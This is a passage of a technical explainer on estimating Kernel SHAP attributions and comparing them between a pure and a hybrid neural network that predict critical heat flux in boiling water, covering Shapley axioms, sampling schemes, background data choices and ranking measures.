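# Comparing two neural networks with Kernel SHAP when their inputs are physically linked

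## What does it mean to credit a prediction to its inputs?

Kernel SHAP divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as one way to estimate SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. These values are based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Kernel SHAP requires only a model's outputs, so it works on a neural network as readily as on a formula. Researchers use it to rank a network's inputs by importance, and sometimes to compare two networks by their rankings. Such comparisons are difficult when the inputs are physically linked, as pressure and steam content are in boiling water.

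### Two networks for critical heat flux

Boiling water cools a hot surface very well up to a limit, the critical heat flux (CHF), at which heat transfer suddenly deteriorates and the surface temperature climbs. This happens when a blanket of vapour cuts the wall off from the coolant in a flow that is mostly liquid, or when the thin film of liquid on the wall dries out in a flow that is mostly steam. In a nuclear reactor, the fuel's metal cladding can then fail and the fuel may melt (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*). The fuel keeps producing heat whether or not the water can absorb it, so designers have to keep a margin below CHF, which limits the power at which many operating reactors can run.

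Engineers have mostly predicted CHF with one of hundreds of formulas fitted to experiments, or with the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table. The data behind that table are now public. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,579 measurements from about 60 years of experiments on water-cooled tubes, with CHF values from 50 to 16,339 kilowatts per square metre.

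The running example here comes from Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, who trained several networks on these data. Two of them matter for what follows, and both receive the same five inputs:

- the tube's diameter
- its heated length
- the pressure
- the mass flux, which is the mass of water passing through each square metre of cross-section per second
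- the outlet equilibrium quality, roughly how far the water has gone from liquid to steam by the end of the tube

The pure network predicts CHF directly from the five numbers. The hybrid network predicts a correction to the lookup table's estimate. In the notation of *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026), the final prediction is $\hat{y} + \hat{r}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the table's estimate and $\hat{r}$ is the network's correction. The general approach of adding a learned residual to an established model goes back to *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019).

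The pure network and the hybrid are nearly equally accurate on tubes held back from training. Furlong and colleagues trained each version 20 times and found a mean error of 8.84% for the pure network and 8.29% for the hybrid, with 95% confidence intervals that almost touch. The table alone had an error of 20.04%. The hybrid's half-point lead is a little suspect, because the table's makers built it from measurements that later served as test data. Furlong and colleagues had ruled out the table as a base model for that reason in the 2025 study of uncertainty.

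The networks' errors diverged when the 2026 team applied them to 4,863 experiments on bundles of rods, which look much more like reactor fuel than tubes do. The pure network's mean error was 21.78% and the hybrid's was 27.33%, a gap the team could not have predicted from the errors on tubes. Some of the gap may be due to which training run the team picked, because the bundle test used only one trained network of each kind.

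The main reason to look past error is that two networks can match on the available data while responding differently to their inputs, and the difference may only show up once conditions change. For example, diameter in a tube is the width of the pipe, but in a bundle it describes the channel between rods, and in about a third of the bundle cases it was larger than any diameter in the training data. An engineer would like to know beforehand which network relies more on diameter. Crediting predictions to inputs also helps check the claim that hybrids are easier to interpret. Advocates argue that the base model supplies most of the physics and leaves the network less to infer, but this argument is based on how the model is built and doesn't establish how the trained correction uses its inputs.

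### Shapley's way of sharing

An attribution is the share of one prediction credited to one input. It can be positive or negative, and here it is measured in kilowatts per square metre. Suppose the pure network predicts 1,800 for one tube test, while its average prediction over the data is 2,000. The attributions for that test must add up to the difference between the two, −200.

Shapley's rule calculates each input's share from the outputs one would expect from the network if only some of the inputs were known. A subset of inputs treated as known is called a coalition. Five inputs have 32 coalitions, including the empty one and the complete one. The value function $v(S)$ gives the network's expected output when only the inputs in coalition $S$ are known.

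In a simplified example with invented values, the network receives only mass flux and quality. It predicts 2,000 when neither is known, 3,000 when only mass flux is known, 1,400 when only quality is known, and 1,800 when both are known. The credit for each input depends on which becomes known first.

| Order | Effect of mass flux | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mass flux first | 3,000 − 2,000 = +1,000 | 1,800 − 3,000 = −1,200 |
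| Quality first | 1,800 − 1,400 = +400 | 1,400 − 2,000 = −600 |
| Average | +700 | −900 |

There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley averages each input's effect over both. The two averages add up to −200, as they should. Quality gets the larger share, even though mass flux has the larger effect on its own (+1,000 against −600), because the inputs interact. Their separate effects would have put the prediction at 2,400, but it is 600 lower. Averaging over both orders assigns half of that reduction to each input.

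With more inputs the idea stays the same. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) lines the players up in random order, with all orders equally likely, and defines a player's value as the expected amount that the player adds to the group already there. Many orders put the same group in front of a given player, and collecting them gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of input $i$ among $d$ inputs:

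$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in coalition $S$. The bracket is the change in expected output when input $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of the inputs.

For the five CHF inputs there are 120 orders, and each input can join 16 different coalitions. The weight is 1/5 when the coalition is empty or holds all four other inputs, 1/20 when it holds one or three, and 1/30 when it holds two. So the effect of adding pressure when no other input is known gets as much weight as the effects of adding it to all six pairs of other inputs combined.

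### Why this rule and no other

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once.

**Efficiency** means that the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which for a network is the prediction minus the average prediction, so the average is not credited to any input.

**Symmetry.** If two inputs have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, they get equal shares. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to this axiom for inputs that carry the same information. When one such input is known to cause the other, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit, and their method drops the axiom to allow this. Inputs that can replace each other also lower each other's shares. For example, in Shapley's glove market, two traders hold a right glove each, a third holds a left glove, and a pair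 sells for a dollar. The holder of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar, and the holders of the right gloves get a sixth each.

The **null player** axiom gives zero credit to an input that changes no coalition's value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this axiom concerns the value function rather than the network. Under some value functions, an input that appears nowhere in the model still gets a share.

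**Additivity** means that if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares under those two. This is useful for the hybrid network, which predicts CHF by adding a learned correction to a lookup-table value. Each input's attribution for the final CHF value equals its attribution for the table value plus its attribution for the correction, provided that the analyst computes both with the same value-function rule and the same data.

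Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms instead of four, folding the null player axiom into efficiency, but the content is the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the steps of the proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms. Any value function, measured from $v(\varnothing)$, is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has a group of inputs, and it equals a fixed amount when every input in the group is known and zero otherwise. Within a piece, inputs outside the group get zero (null player), and the members split the amount equally (symmetry and efficiency). Each input's total credit is then the sum of its shares across the pieces (additivity). In the two-input game, the pieces are +1,000 for mass flux, −600 for quality and −600 for the pair. Splitting the pair's amount equally again gives +700 for mass flux and −900 for quality.

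How much this settles depends on whether one accepts the axioms. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should add up when inputs interact, and whether a Shapley value ten times as large means that a variable is ten times as important. The second concern seems less serious for a single CHF prediction, where −900 at least has a unit and a reference point. The first still applies, because splitting the joint −600 equally is a reasonable convention that neither the network nor the physics of boiling requires.

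### A network cannot run with an input missing

The formula also assumes that a game can go on when a player is absent, but a neural network built to take five numbers can't run on four. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) make this point in a section of *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* headed "Machine learning models are not coalitional games".

Entering a zero for pressure doesn't remove it from the calculation, because the CHF networks use standardized inputs and zero means average pressure. One could instead train a separate network for every coalition of inputs, as an older technique, Shapley regression values, does. That would take 32 networks for the CHF problem, and the result would describe all of them together, when the engineer wanted to know about the one network going into the reactor code.

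Every Shapley method for an already trained network therefore includes a rule for filling in the missing inputs. The simplest rule is to substitute one fixed reference value. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa, 2024), a review of work on fluid dynamics and heat transfer, describes this approach. The choice of reference can change how much credit each input gets, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each input gets 1/2, but with (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1.

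Most analysts average over many rows of data, called the background data, rather than pick a single reference. The marginal rule draws the missing inputs from those rows without regard to the known ones, which gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$, where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar{S}}$ the drawn ones. The conditional rule draws only values that fit the known ones, which gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

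The two rules give the same result if the inputs are independent, but they generally differ when the inputs are dependent, as in a boiling tube. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they offered independence as a simplifying assumption, and Kernel SHAP, which estimates the shares by weighted regression, normally follows the marginal rule. The uniqueness proof establishes that there is one set of shares for each value function, but the analyst still has to choose the value function.

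### From one prediction to a whole dataset

A Shapley value of −900 for quality applies to one tube test. In another test, with colder water at the outlet, quality's Shapley value for the same network might be +900. To describe the network in general, an analyst has to combine many such explanations. According to *φ-Table* (2025), analysts commonly average the absolute values over a sample of predictions and rank the inputs by the result, a format that leaves out direction, uncertainty and stability.

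Dropping the signs before averaging keeps positive and negative credits from cancelling. With their signs, +900 and −900 average to zero, even though quality moved both predictions a long way. If the analyst explains the same rows that serve as background data, the efficiency property makes the signed averages of all the inputs sum to zero. The absolute averages, however, no longer add up to any particular quantity.

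Other summaries over a dataset measure something more clearly defined. One family of global Shapley values uses the fraction of the output's variance that a coalition explains as its value function. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting shares can be read as percentages of that variance, while it is less clear what the values for single predictions measure. For classifiers, Frye and colleagues average the signed attributions for the correct class to get each input's share of the model's accuracy. A mean absolute SHAP value instead measures how far an input typically moves the prediction from the average, regardless of whether it moves the prediction toward or away from the measured CHF.

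## How does Kernel SHAP estimate Shapley values?

Kernel SHAP explains one prediction at a time, so computing a mean absolute SHAP value requires running it on every prediction in the sample. For each prediction, it runs the network on many altered copies of the background data to estimate the value function, then fits a linear model to the estimates. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

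### Splicing the data

Suppose an engineer wants to explain the pure network's prediction for one tube test, and has other tests to serve as background data. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a coalition, for example pressure and quality. Diameter, heated length and mass flux then count as missing.
2. Copy every background row and overwrite its pressure and quality with the values from the test in question.
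3. Run the network on these spliced rows and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of $v(S)$ for this coalition.
4. Repeat the first three steps for other coalitions.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the averages, and force the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

With invented values, the splicing step looks like this for one background row:

| | Diameter (mm) | Heated length (m) | Pressure (MPa) | Mass flux (kg/m²s) | Quality |
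|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test to explain | 8 | 1.0 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Background row | 12 | 3.0 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| Spliced row | 12 | 3.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.30 |

The network accepts any five numbers, so it produces an output for the spliced row even if no real tube could run under those conditions.

The coalitions with every input known and with none known need no splicing. Their values are $v(N)$, the network's prediction for the test, and $v(\varnothing)$, the baseline, which is the average prediction over the background rows.

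### Fitting the attributions

The linear model approximates the value of a coalition as the baseline plus one number for each known input. It usually can't match every coalition, because the inputs interact, so the regression looks for the numbers that come closest overall. With $M$ inputs, it solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<M}\pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

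where the weight of a coalition depends only on its size $s$:

$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

For the five CHF inputs the weights are:

| Known inputs | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete coalition, so their weights are infinite. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as constraints, so the linear model has to match the baseline exactly for the empty coalition and the prediction exactly for the complete one.

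The two-input example from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. Mass flux alone raised the expected output by 1,000, and quality alone lowered it by 600. Without the constraint, the best fit would be +1,000 and −600, but these add up to +400, and under the constraint they must add up to −200. Because both coalitions have the same weight, subtracting 300 from each value removes the extra 600 with the least squared error. That leaves +700 and −900, the same values we got by averaging over the two orders.

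### Why these weights return Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee took the idea of the regression from LIME, an earlier method that also explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. LIME's weights are based on judgement, and in general its coefficients are not Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the weights given by the formula above make the coefficients Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they discovered that econometricians already had an equivalent result.

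They explain the connection by noting that Shapley's formula is a difference of averages, and that an average is itself the solution to a least-squares problem. The algebra makes this more concrete. Setting the derivative of the weighted error to zero gives one equation per input. A calculation by Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, shows that each equation contains that input's own attribution times a constant, plus a term that is the same for all inputs. Subtracting the equation for input $j$ from the one for input $i$ removes the common term, along with every coalition that contains both inputs or neither. What remains is

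$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

Shapley's formula gives the same difference between the attributions of any two inputs. The constraint also fixes the sum of the attributions, so they must all equal the Shapley values.

The bracket is the change in expected output when input $i$ replaces input $j$ alongside the same group $T$ of other inputs. For pressure and quality, $T$ is drawn from the remaining three inputs, which form eight possible groups. The empty group and the full group of three each get a weight of 1/4, and the other six get 1/12 each, so each group size has the same total weight. If the regression weighted all 30 coalitions equally, each of the eight groups would get a weight of 1/8, and the result would no longer be a Shapley value.

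The regression also makes fuller use of the network's outputs. Shapley's formula needs pairs of coalitions that differ by one input, whereas the regression uses every coalition value to help estimate all the attributions at once.

### Five inputs need no sampling

The CHF inputs form 32 coalitions, including the empty and complete ones. The other 30 require 3,000 network evaluations per test with 100 background rows. An analyst can therefore evaluate every coalition, so the choice of coalitions adds no error beyond computer rounding. Any difference between two Kernel SHAP runs on the same network and the same test then comes from the background data.

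Software doesn't always work this way by default, so it is worth checking the settings. The documentation of SHAP, the Python library that most analysts use for this, gives these for its Kernel SHAP explainer:

| Setting | Default | Effect with five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample count | $2M+2048$ | 2,058, far more than the 30 coalitions |
| Regularisation | Select the top 10 inputs (since version 0.47.0) | All five inputs stay in |
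| Background data | None; the user supplies the rows | The user's choice determines the baseline and the attributions |

The default sample count covers every coalition for up to 11 inputs. With 12 inputs, there are 4,094 coalitions, but the default sample count is 2,072. The regularisation setting starts to matter at about the same number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the library keeps the ten that look most important and assigns zero to the rest, so an input may get zero only because it ranked eleventh. Before version 0.47.0, the library made this selection only if it had evaluated less than a fifth of the possible coalitions. Rankings for models with more than ten inputs could therefore differ between versions of the software.

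Accuracy also depends on whether an implementation repeats coalitions. Musco and Witter tested several versions with a budget of 40 evaluations on the Iris dataset, which has four inputs and so only 14 coalitions to evaluate. A basic version that drew coalitions at random with repeats still had a mean relative squared error of 0.033, because the repeats sometimes left other coalitions out. The SHAP library's version takes all coalitions of a given size whenever its budget allows, and its error was about five billionths.

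The R package *kernelshap* avoids the problem by default for up to eight inputs, computing exact values for the chosen background data.

### When there are too many coalitions

Most research on Kernel SHAP's accuracy concerns models with many more inputs than the CHF networks have. Twenty inputs already have more than a million coalitions, and Cremades and colleagues mention turbulence simulations with billions of variables. For models this large, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the regression to the sample.

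*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) studies the error in the sampled estimate. The estimate converges to the correct Shapley values as the number of coalitions grows, but Covert and Lee couldn't prove that it is unbiased for a finite sample. They therefore built an unbiased version, which calculates part of the regression exactly and estimates only the rest. In 250 runs on a prediction from a census income dataset, almost all of the original version's error came from random variation rather than bias, and the unbiased version varied much more. They recommend the original, and the case for it looks strong. For example, if the inputs don't interact, the original gives exact answers once it has enough distinct coalitions to solve the equations, while the unbiased version still fluctuates.

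Covert and Lee also proposed a rule for when to stop sampling, since Kernel SHAP doesn't specify how many coalitions are enough. Their method estimates the standard deviation of each attribution during sampling, and stops when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. They assumed that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as they had seen in experiments. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, later proved this for large samples. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many coalitions.

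Paired sampling reduces the error with less computation. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement. If it draws pressure and quality, it also evaluates diameter, heated length and mass flux. From the pair, we can calculate how much pressure and quality add when they come first, $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, and when they come last, $v(N)-v(N\setminus S)$. An interaction between pressure and mass flux is absent from the first difference and fully present in the second, so their average contains half of it, as Shapley's rule requires.

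Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired Kernel SHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two inputs at a time. It then needs only $M-1$ suitable coalitions and their complements, which is 38 evaluations for 20 inputs. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, but the result helps explain why pairing works so well when pairwise interactions dominate. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that pairing never increases the variance in large samples, but their proof compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. Covert and Lee's theorem accounts for the extra evaluations, but it applies to the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP and needs a condition that some value functions may not meet.

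Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets. Ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average. Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes the probability of drawing each coalition. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. With 20 inputs, about 15% of its draws have a single known input and only 3% have ten. Leverage SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a regression depends on each data point. A coalition with $s$ of the $M$ inputs known has a score of $1/\binom{M}{s}$, so every coalition size gets the same share of the draws, about 5% each for 20 inputs. Leverage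 SHAP then adjusts the regression weights for the new probabilities, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

They proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $M\log M$ is enough to give, with high probability, a fit nearly as good as one that uses all coalitions. The bound on the attributions themselves is looser when the inputs interact strongly, because even the true Shapley values then fit the coalition values badly. Their released code counts samples slightly differently from the version in the proof, but they expect the guarantee to hold for it too. They note that later work has established similar guarantees for ordinary Kernel SHAP.

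In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version on average, but the advantage varied a lot. With ten evaluations per input, the mean relative squared error fell from 0.0030 to 0.0002 on the California housing data, but only from 0.0071 to 0.0051 on the NHANES health data. The tests deliberately used few evaluations. The California data have eight inputs, so the library's default number of evaluations would have covered all 254 coalitions and left no estimation error to reduce. On Iris, where both methods had enough evaluations for every coalition, their errors were identical.

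An alternative, which Mayer and Wüthrich call PermutationSHAP, samples orders of the inputs instead of coalitions. If a model is a sum of parts that share no inputs, a single random order gives each part the right total credit, an advantage Kernel SHAP lacks. In their example with ten inputs, a pair of orders also gave a more precise estimate than a pair of coalitions, but it took 20 evaluations instead of two. After adjusting for this difference, Kernel SHAP was more precise.

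### Choosing the background data

For the CHF networks, the background data affect the result more than any of these sampling schemes do. The effect is visible in a linear model with independent inputs, for which Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the coefficient times the difference between the input and its background average. Suppose that predicted CHF falls by 20 kilowatts per square metre for each percentage point of quality, and that the test has a quality of 30%. The attribution to quality is then −400 kilowatts per square metre if the background averages 10%, but +200 if it averages 40%.

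The background is a source of noise, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as part of the quantity that the method estimates, because each background defines its own value function. The engineer therefore has to choose which population of tests to compare with, and separately check how well the chosen rows represent it.

Analysts often use about 100 rows of background data. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) reports that the library warns of slower run times when a user supplies as few as 110 rows. The warning is about speed, but it could lead people to settle on 100.

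In the linear example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the data. The average of 100 random rows will typically be off by 2.5 points, which shifts quality's attribution by 50 kilowatts per square metre. With 1,000 rows, the typical shift is 16. Every test shares the same background and therefore the same shift, so explaining more tests doesn't average it away. A mean absolute SHAP value is affected less, because the shift makes some attributions larger and others smaller.

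Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that rankings still change with the background data for a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 21 variables. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes and ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. A score for whether neighbouring variables kept their order, where 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Broad positions in the ranking were much steadier, scoring 0.87 at 100 rows and 0.92 at 1,000. The variables in the middle moved the most.

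Yuan and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a faster method for neural networks that also relies on background rows, so their figures don't apply exactly to Kernel SHAP. A ranking of five inputs has fewer near-ties than a ranking of 21. But two CHF inputs with similar scores could easily swap ranks if the background has only 100 rows.

Hwang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and used Kernel SHAP to explain the same predictions five times, with a new random background of 100 rows each time. The top-ranked inputs often changed between runs, even for predictions that the model made with high confidence. For one rejected loan applicant, two runs had no inputs in common among their top three. That applicant's dataset had 16 inputs, so the choice of coalitions may have added to the variation. The other three datasets had only eight or ten inputs, and the budget of 1,024 coalitions was enough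 to cover every possible coalition, so the background alone must account for the differences between their runs. These rankings were for single predictions, and a ranking averaged over thousands of tests should be steadier.

Hwang and colleagues also found that replacing the background with a few K-means cluster centres made their results vary less from run to run, but the attributions could differ sharply from those for the full background. A cluster centre is an average of several rows, and a nonlinear network's output for that average generally differs from its average output over those rows. Suppose a CHF network predicts 3,000 for one test and 1,000 for another, but 1,600 for the point halfway between them. A background with both tests has a baseline of 2,000, while using their centre gives 1,600 on every run.

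*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* proposes a different summary, a small set of rows that an algorithm picks to match the distribution of the whole dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that it could reduce differences in the size of the attributions, but the rankings remained about as unstable as with random rows.

With five inputs, it is probably best to use all the data. Thirty coalitions and 24,579 background rows require about 740,000 network outputs per test, or 740 million to explain 1,000 tests. Hwang and colleagues needed about 920 million for one run on 9,000 credit predictions, which took around 24 hours on a single graphics processor. If that is too slow, using fewer rows reduces the computation proportionally. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a trial with 100 rows and then using as many as the computing budget allows.

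Using every row as the background removes the randomness of sampling, but the engineer still has to decide whether those rows are the right comparison. The CHF data come from experiments that laboratories chose to run over 60 years, and a reactor doesn't operate under those conditions in the same proportions. With the full dataset as the background, the attributions explain why one prediction differs from that of a typical experiment. An engineer who wants to know why it differs from other predictions near a reactor's operating pressure needs a background of such cases, where pressure will probably receive a smaller attribution because it varies less. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices with any ranking, and readers seem to need at least that much to interpret one.

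### A precise answer to the marginal question

With all 30 coalitions and a full background, the engineer has the exact marginal Shapley values for that network and that background. These values are still not based on the conditional expectation, which is the network's expected prediction when someone learns the pressure of a real test and adjusts their expectations about its quality to match.

All the guarantees above take the value function as given, and Mayer and Wüthrich explicitly leave the choice between the two rules to others. A confidence interval from Covert and Lee's method narrows around the marginal Shapley value as the number of coalitions grows, however strongly pressure and quality depend on each other. The interval accounts for the error from sampling coalitions but not for any difference between the marginal and conditional values. To get conditional Shapley values, an analyst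 has to change how the splicing step fills in the missing inputs but can keep the same weights and regression.

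## How are the attributions of two networks compared?

With five inputs and 1,000 tube tests to explain, Kernel SHAP produces 5,000 attributions for each network. The mean absolute SHAP value reduces them to one number per input:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the attribution of input $j$ in test $i$, and $n$ is the number of tests. Researchers compare two networks by placing their bar charts of $I_j$, or the rankings drawn from them, side by side.

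*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (Mahdian, Ender and Pardy, 2026) compares feature importance across 21 models that predict the thickness of a polymer fibre drawn from a solution by a high voltage. The data came from 96 experiments, and the four inputs were the solution's concentration, the voltage, the flow rate and the distance to the collector. Concentration ranked first in every model. The order of the other three inputs varied, even among models with similar accuracy.

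*From interpretability to inference* (2019) lists strong monotonicity as a property of Shapley values: if an input adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution is at least as large in the first. This gives some basis for comparing pressure in the pure network with pressure in the hybrid. But according to *Shapley in Context* (2026), which deals with models of financial language, there is no general way to compare different inputs across different models, such as pressure in one and diameter in the other.

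### What has to match

The engineer has to compute both sets of attributions under the same conditions. Otherwise even a single network can appear to differ from itself.

An input's mean absolute SHAP value depends on how much the input varies across the explained tests as well as on how strongly the network responds to it. In the earlier linear example, predicted CHF fell by 20 kilowatts per square metre for each percentage point of quality. If quality is normally distributed around the background average with a standard deviation of 25 points, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 400 kilowatts per square metre. If the engineer explains only tests from a narrower range, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the value for the same network drops to about 80. For the CHF networks, a natural choice of tests to explain is the set of 1,216 tube tests that Furlong and colleagues held back for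 the final evaluation of every model.

Both networks also need the same background data, and it's safest to save the chosen rows and load them for each run. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that the SHAP library's explainer for linear models can silently draw 100 random rows from a larger background unless the user changes a setting. Two models could then get different backgrounds from the same file.

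Both models also have to use the same rule for filling in missing inputs. Mahdian and colleagues used Kernel SHAP for some models and TreeSHAP, a faster method for decision trees, for others. TreeSHAP offers both the marginal and the conditional rule, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, so a comparison that mixes the two methods should state which rule the analyst chose for the trees.

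Input sets are harder to match because CHF researchers use several. Furlong and colleagues describe three:

| Formulation | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Inlet-based | Diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux, and inlet subcooling or temperature |
| Semilocal (the running example) | Diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux, outlet quality |
| Fully local | Diameter, pressure, mass flux, outlet quality |

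Without heated length, the pure network's mean error on tubes rises by about five percentage points, to 13.77%. A network trained without heated length may also rely more on diameter or mass flux to compensate. If diameter then ranks higher in the local network than in the semilocal one, the cause may be the engineer's choice of inputs rather than how the two networks use the same information.

Finally, the attributions for both networks have to explain the same output, a condition that is easy to break by accident for CHF. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* requires a shared output within each of its comparisons, because a disagreement could otherwise come from what the methods explain rather than from how well they explain it.

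### Logarithms and percentages

CHF varies so widely that some researchers train their networks on its logarithm. Ahmed and Zio (2025) did so in *Explainable critical heat flux prediction in vertical circular channels*, with the same five inputs as the running example. Applying Kernel SHAP to the raw output of such a network gives attributions in log CHF. An attribution of +0.1 multiplies the prediction by about 1.105, whereas an attribution of +100 from the pure network adds 100 kilowatts per square metre.

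The bars differ in height, and their ranking can change too. Suppose CHF equals $3{,}000\,uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent. $u$ is 1 in nine tests out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth, while $v$ is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. One network predicts CHF perfectly, and another predicts its logarithm perfectly.

| Input | Mean absolute SHAP value for CHF | Mean absolute SHAP value for ln CHF |
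|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 486 (47%) | 0.41 (67%) |
| $v$ | 546 (53%) | 0.20 (33%) |

The two networks make the same predictions, but $v$ ranks first for one and $u$ for the other. The logarithm gives more weight to the rare tests in which CHF falls to a tenth.

Mahdian and colleagues write that using ranks removes differences in prediction scale. That's true if the scales differ by a constant factor, as kilowatts and megawatts do, but not if one is logarithmic. The same problem arises with classifiers, since *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains yes-or-no predictions in log-odds, while Hwang and colleagues explained probabilities, and the two scales may rank inputs differently.

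Kernel SHAP needs only a network's outputs, so the engineer can wrap the logarithmic network in a function that converts each output back to CHF, and explain the wrapped version. The conversion has to happen before Kernel SHAP averages over the background rows. Exponentiating the finished attributions instead gives factors that multiply together, which still can't be compared with the pure network's attributions.

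Converting the bars to percentages doesn't solve the problem, as the table shows. It also removes the overall size of the effects. Bars of 500, 300 and 200 for one network and 50, 30 and 20 for the other both become 50%, 30% and 20%, although the first network's predictions vary far more. The percentages must also add up to 100, so an input's share can fall just because another input's effect grew.

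The comparison also depends on whether the analyst normalises before or after averaging. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of how people and language models punish unfairness, compares separately trained classifiers by dividing each SHAP value by the sum of the absolute SHAP values for the same trial. Every trial then gets equal weight, however small its effects. Suppose two inputs have absolute attributions of 900 and 100 in one tube test, and of 2 and 8 in each of two others. The first input's mean absolute value is about eight times the second's, but if we convert each test to percentages before averaging, the first input's share is 43% and the second's is 57%.

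### Measuring agreement between rankings

Many studies summarise the match between two rankings in one number. With $M$ inputs, Spearman's correlation is based on how many places each input moves, $\delta_j$, and Kendall's on how many pairs of inputs keep their order ($C$) or reverse it ($D$). If there are no ties:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j\delta_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}\qquad\qquad\tau=\frac{C-D}{M(M-1)/2}$$

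Both rank correlations equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the first $k$ inputs that the two rankings share. *MCIR* (2026) reports disagreement over the whole ranking separately from disagreement over the top, which is sensible because the two can differ.

The table shows how each measure changes when two neighbours swap places in the ranking of the five CHF inputs. The last column gives rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues use. It averages the overlap at every depth of the ranking and gives the top more weight.

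| Inputs that swap | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
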